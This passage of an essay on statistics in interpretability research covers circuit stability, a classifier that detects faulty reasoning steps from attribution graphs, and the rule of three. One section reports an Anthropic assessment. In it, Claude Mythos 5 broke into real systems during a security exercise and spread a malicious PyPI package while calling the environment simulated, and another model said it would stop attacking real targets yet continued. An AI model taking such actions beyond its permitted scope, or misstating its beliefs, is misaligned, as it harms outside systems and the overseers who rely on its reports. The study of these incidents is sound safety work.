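Méloux and colleagues found that circuits stayed fairly stable when they paraphrased the prompts, with a Jaccard index of about 0.8. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' result, but Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual sentences, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. The averaging may have hidden differences between prompts. Any two lambda particles are of the same kind, but a model may process two prompts differently even when a person would assign them to the same task.

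An average can also depend on a few extreme cases. Wu and colleagues found one sentence on which a circuit's faithfulness was about 20 away from the ideal value of 1, and traced such scores to the formula's denominator. If the full model's preference changes by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the faithfulness is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. If 99 other prompts each have a faithfulness of 0.75, this one meaningless value raises the average to 0.95 and makes a mediocre circuit look nearly perfect.

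### Where the two criticisms agree

Olah and Jermyn want researchers to spend more time looking, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks for more statistics, but both object to measuring one thing and drawing a conclusion about another. Loss recovered may not indicate whether features make sense, and a probe's success may not show that the network computed the property. More data would not have helped in either case, because the tanh autoencoders did recover more loss and the probes on BERT did beat guessing.

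Both also accept that exploration needs different rules from testing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that is meant to generate hypotheses. Olah and Jermyn do not object to measurement once researchers have good reason to trust what they are measuring, and their signal of structure already requires them to rule out other sources of a pattern. A random network is a practical way to check for one of them.

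Neither remedy can replace the other. Features from a random network can look sensible to someone reading their descriptions, but a comparison with trained features would reveal the problem. That comparison would probably have missed the fault in the tanh autoencoders, whose features came from a trained model and scored well. The Anthropic researchers found that fault by reading the features, then identified its cause with a simple statistic, how often each feature was active.

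## Counting over many attribution graphs

With a time projection chamber, a computer measured every recorded event in the same way, so physicists could count events and also examine them individually. Interpretability researchers can compute thousands of attribution graphs, but a person can read only a few. To count the rest, researchers need a program that takes the same measurements from every graph.

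In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built such a program to find mistakes in a language model's written reasoning. They knew of no earlier attempt to check reasoning from the structure of these graphs.

### From reasoning steps to numbers

The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Zhao and colleagues had it solve three kinds of problem and split its written solutions into steps:

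| Problems | Steps | Share of steps that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions, such as "(True or False) and True" | 126,624 | 0.2% |
| Arithmetic with single-digit numbers and brackets | 155,434 | 1.2% |
| GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in words | 8,737 | 6.6% |

A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each step was correct. For the first two kinds of problem, a program also checked the steps, and Zhao and colleagues kept only those on which the program and Llama agreed. People who labelled a sample of about 700 steps agreed with Llama 84.1% of the time and with each other 87.3%. Most disagreements concerned steps that followed an earlier mistake, so the researchers discarded everything after the first wrong step in a solution.

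They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders and computed an attribution graph at the last token of each step. After pruning the graph, they reduced it to a fixed list of numbers of three kinds:

- **Overall figures,** such as how many features are active and how probable the model's top next token is.
- **Figures about the nodes,** such as the average and highest activation, the influence of the error terms, and how many features are active in each layer.
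- **Figures about the shape,** such as how densely the nodes are connected and the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

A classifier then learned to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong. It used gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

### How well the classifier did

Zhao and colleagues compared it with ten other methods. Some used only the model's output probabilities, and others used its activations, including a linear probe and a small neural-network probe. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of problem, and shows what happened when they trained the graph classifier on one kind and tested it on another:

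| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Best of the ten other methods | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Graph classifier trained on Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Graph classifier trained on arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| Graph classifier trained on GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Graph classifier trained on all three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

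The graph classifier beat every other method when trained and tested on the same kind of problem. The Boolean result is the least certain, because the test set was a fifth of the data and so contained only about 50 wrong steps.

The probes were weak baselines. For two of the three kinds of problem, the linear probe did best on the tokens' initial representations, before the model has computed anything from them. A better probe might narrow the gap.

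The classifier mostly failed on new kinds of problem. When trained on GSM8K, it ranked Boolean steps slightly worse than chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that mistakes in different tasks leave different traces in the graphs. Training on all three kinds of problem restored most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several kinds of trace, but only if it is trained on labelled mistakes of each kind.

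Even with the arithmetic score of 0.925, most of the classifier's alarms would be false. To catch 95% of wrong steps, it also had to flag 37% of correct ones. In 100,000 steps, 1,200 would be wrong. The classifier would catch 1,140 of them but also flag about 36,600 correct steps, so only 3% of its alarms would be true. Stricter thresholds raise that share but catch fewer mistakes.

It is also unclear how far the classifier detects a faulty computation. It still scored 0.860 on arithmetic when the researchers used the graph from the end of the previous step, before the model had written the wrong step. On GSM8K, the earlier graph worked as well as the later one. The classifier may therefore be partly detecting that a mistake is likely, perhaps because the problem is hard. The number of operations cannot fully explain its performance, since it kept its advantage among arithmetic problems of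 the same length. It may also be using a step's position, because every wrong step is the last one kept from its solution.

The shape of the graph mattered least to the classifier. On arithmetic, removing the statistics about shape lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those about the nodes lowered it to 0.883. The classifier seems to rely more on how many features are active, and how strongly, than on how they connect. Logistic regression did better than gradient boosting on Boolean problems and GSM8K.

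### Two corrected mistakes

Zhao and colleagues then went back from the measurements to individual graphs. In one problem, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7, and got 105 instead of 147. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the measurements that contributed most to its decision indicated an unusually strong feature in a late layer. In the graph, they found one strong feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero and reran the step, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the right answer.

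In a second problem, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. This time the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model multiplied 41 by −1 instead.

This is how a combined method should work. The classifier selects a case, the graph suggests a cause, and an intervention tests it. But two successes are little evidence about the other mistakes, and Zhao and colleagues call the first a proof of concept. Suppressing a multiplication feature would probably stop correct multiplications as well. To find out whether such features cause mistakes in general, researchers would have to repeat the intervention on random samples of both wrong and correct steps.

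### What a graph loses when it becomes numbers

The density of a graph with V nodes and E edges is E / (V(V − 1)), the share of possible edges that exist. A graph with 50 nodes and 490 edges has a density of 0.2, whatever its features represent. The Dallas and Oakland graphs might well have almost the same density and path lengths, even though different state features determine their answers.

In the multiplication mistake, for example, a strong multiplication feature is a fault when the model should be adding, but the same feature is right one step later. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier does not check whether a feature suits the problem. They also found that wrong steps, when plotted by their graph measurements, fall mostly within the range of correct ones.

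Physicists lost less by reducing a picture to a number than researchers do by reducing an attribution graph to one. A known law gives a particle's mass from the energy and momentum of its tracks, and mass means the same thing in every event. No such law connects the density of a graph to the correctness of an answer. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), which compares graphs of correct and incorrect answers based on retrieved documents, treats a longer path through the graph as a sign of more genuine multi-step reasoning. But Ameisen and colleagues found that path length also depends on the kind of transcoder, so it partly measures the instrument.

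Researchers can keep more of the meaning by counting named features instead of shapes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) counts how often the features that best predict a probe's reading appear in the graphs of 100 prompts, compared with random features. The predictive features appeared more often than the random ones, especially for toxicity and sentiment and less so for reasoning. The graphs otherwise varied considerably from prompt to prompt.

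*Circuit-Diff* (2026) pools the graphs of one fact over several phrasings. If a feature has the scores Φ₁ to Φₘ on m phrasings, its pooled score is:

((Φ₁^ρ + … + Φₘ^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ)

The choice of ρ determines which kind of feature ranks highest. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Both average 1. The first gets 1 whether ρ is ½ or 2, but the second gets 0.25 with ρ = ½ and 2 with ρ = 2. Setting ρ = ½ therefore favors features that recur, as a logic physicist might have wanted, while ρ = 2 favors features with a single high score. The method also discards features whose effect changes direction between phrasings, so the consistency of the remaining ones is partly due to this selection.

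Counts of components depend on the counting rule too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a component belongs to a task's circuit if it ranks highly on a large enough share of prompts. Raising that share from 50% to 75% made circuits of neurons 5 to 10 times smaller. Two methods of assigning influence also produced different circuits for the same tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B models, their circuits of larger components had an overlap of only 0.15 to 0.45.

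Another approach is to summarize the graphs in words. *ADAG* (2026) does this for several kinds of prompts, including questions about state capitals like the one about Dallas. It groups the nodes automatically and has a language model describe each group. The descriptions preserve what the features are about, but someone still has to decide which ones describe the same mechanism before counting them.

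### A count within one transcript

In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 was told in the exercise's instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

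To check whether the activations matched these statements, the researchers used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into a paragraph of text. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, training rewards descriptions from which the original activations can be rebuilt, but does not directly reward them for being faithful or easy to interpret.

At one point Mythos 5 wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the description of its activations referred to a real one. This was a single case, so Anthropic counted how often such mismatches occurred. The model had explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the description contained a signal that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that they were simulated.

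A second tool compared activations with those that usually come before particular words. It detected activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic considers the two results inconclusive on their own but "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

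That caution is justified, because there is no background rate to compare the 19% with. These descriptions can contain things that are not in the activations. Suppose they mentioned a real environment at 15% of such actions even when the model was in a genuine simulation. The expected number would then be 35, and the observed 44 would be less than two sigma above it. With a background of 5%, the expected number would be 12, and chance would be a very poor explanation. Both calculations treat the 234 actions as independent, although neighbouring actions share most of their context.

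Anthropic looked for a background in another model's transcript. It asked an internal research model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 answers, the model said it would not attack real targets but carried on anyway, and in 10 of these the descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalization. The researchers found no reliable signal of rationalization in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

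How much this comparison adds depends on how many answers it included. The model said it would not proceed in 225 answers, then continued the task in 210 of them and stopped in 15. If the comparison consisted of those 15, a signal that appears in 10 of the 210 would be absent from all 15 by chance 48% of the time, even if it were equally common in both groups.

The assessment relied more on other evidence. When researchers edited the transcript to make the internet look more real, Mythos 5 said in 88% of reruns at one point that its target might be real, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of those reruns, much as before. Anthropic has also tested how well its interpretability tools help an AI agent make predictions about a model. Some of the tools' outputs helped, but others missed the relevant information or misled the agent. The outputs almost never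 contained causal claims.

The 19% is the prevalence of a signal within one transcript, which Anthropic studied because something had gone wrong in it. It does not indicate how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere, which depends heavily on the population of transcripts sampled. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from many models and tasks and found four such incidents, or one in 120 million. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The one-in-120-million rate is a poor guide to how Mythos 5 behaves in comparable situations, because most of the transcripts searched never put a model in one.

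### From confirmed cases to a share

Suppose researchers draw n prompts at random and confirm a mechanism in every one. They can then put an upper limit on the share of exceptions in the whole population. If that share is r, the probability of drawing n prompts without meeting an exception is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of r that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

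The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Physicists set limits on monopoles by the same reasoning, but used 2.3 instead of 3 because they wanted 90% confidence.

Eypasch and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), crediting it to the statistician James Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

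| Random prompts, all confirmed | Exact 95% limit on exceptions | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | – |
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Even if Zhao and colleagues had picked their two corrected mistakes at random, the same kind of intervention might fail on up to 78% of other mistakes. For the six places in the Dallas experiment, the limit would be 39%.

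The limit applies to the rate of exceptions in the population, and the rate in the next sample may be higher. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) say in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that people have wrongly treated 3 as a reasonable upper limit on the number of future events. If the true rate of exceptions is 3%, another 100 prompts will contain more than three exceptions about 35% of the time.

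None of this works for prompts that researchers picked by hand. Suppose a model uses a mechanism on 60% of prompts, and only those prompts give readable graphs. A researcher who collects 100 readable graphs will find the mechanism in all of them. The rule would put exceptions at no more than 3% of prompts, when the true rate is 40%. With random prompts, the chance of 100 confirmations in a row would be 0.6¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion trillion. Collecting 1,000 readable graphs would only tighten the false limit. A random sample of readable graphs would support a limit only for prompts that give readable graphs.

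Even with random prompts, the limit also depends on the observations being independent and the test recognizing every exception. Ten phrasings of each of ten facts may give little more information than ten independent observations, for which the limit is 26% instead of 3%. If the test detects only a share s of the exceptions, the limit becomes about 3/(ns), so missing half of them doubles it.

### A sample with interventions

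For a study to be convincing, researchers would have to define the population of prompts before looking at any graphs. For the Dallas mechanism, they might list 5,000 cities, ask for the capital of each city's state in several fixed wordings, and include every prompt the model answers correctly. They would also write down what counts as the mechanism, for example a path from the city through features for its state to the capital. They would then draw prompts at random and keep all of them in the results, including those with unreadable graphs.

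Interventions take more work than automatic counts, but the researchers could use a smaller number of them to correct the count. Suppose a program finds the path in 240 of 300 random prompts. The researchers choose 60 of those 240 at random and swap in the features for another state, and the model names the other state's capital in 54 cases, or 90%. They also try swaps on 30 of the 60 prompts without a visible path, and 6 of them work, or 20%. The estimated prevalence is:

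0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The margin of error is about 7 percentage points, most of it due to the small number of interventions. The second group of swaps matters because an attribution graph can miss a mechanism as well as show one that isn't there.

The study would need null models for both parts. To learn how often the counting program finds a path by chance, the researchers could run it on a network with randomized weights or search the real graphs for randomly chosen features. They could also repeat the swaps with random features of the same strength. If those swaps produced the other state's capital nearly as often, the 90% would mean very little. They would also need weaker interventions, such as removing the "Texas" features without adding others, to estimate how much the model normally relies on the state features.
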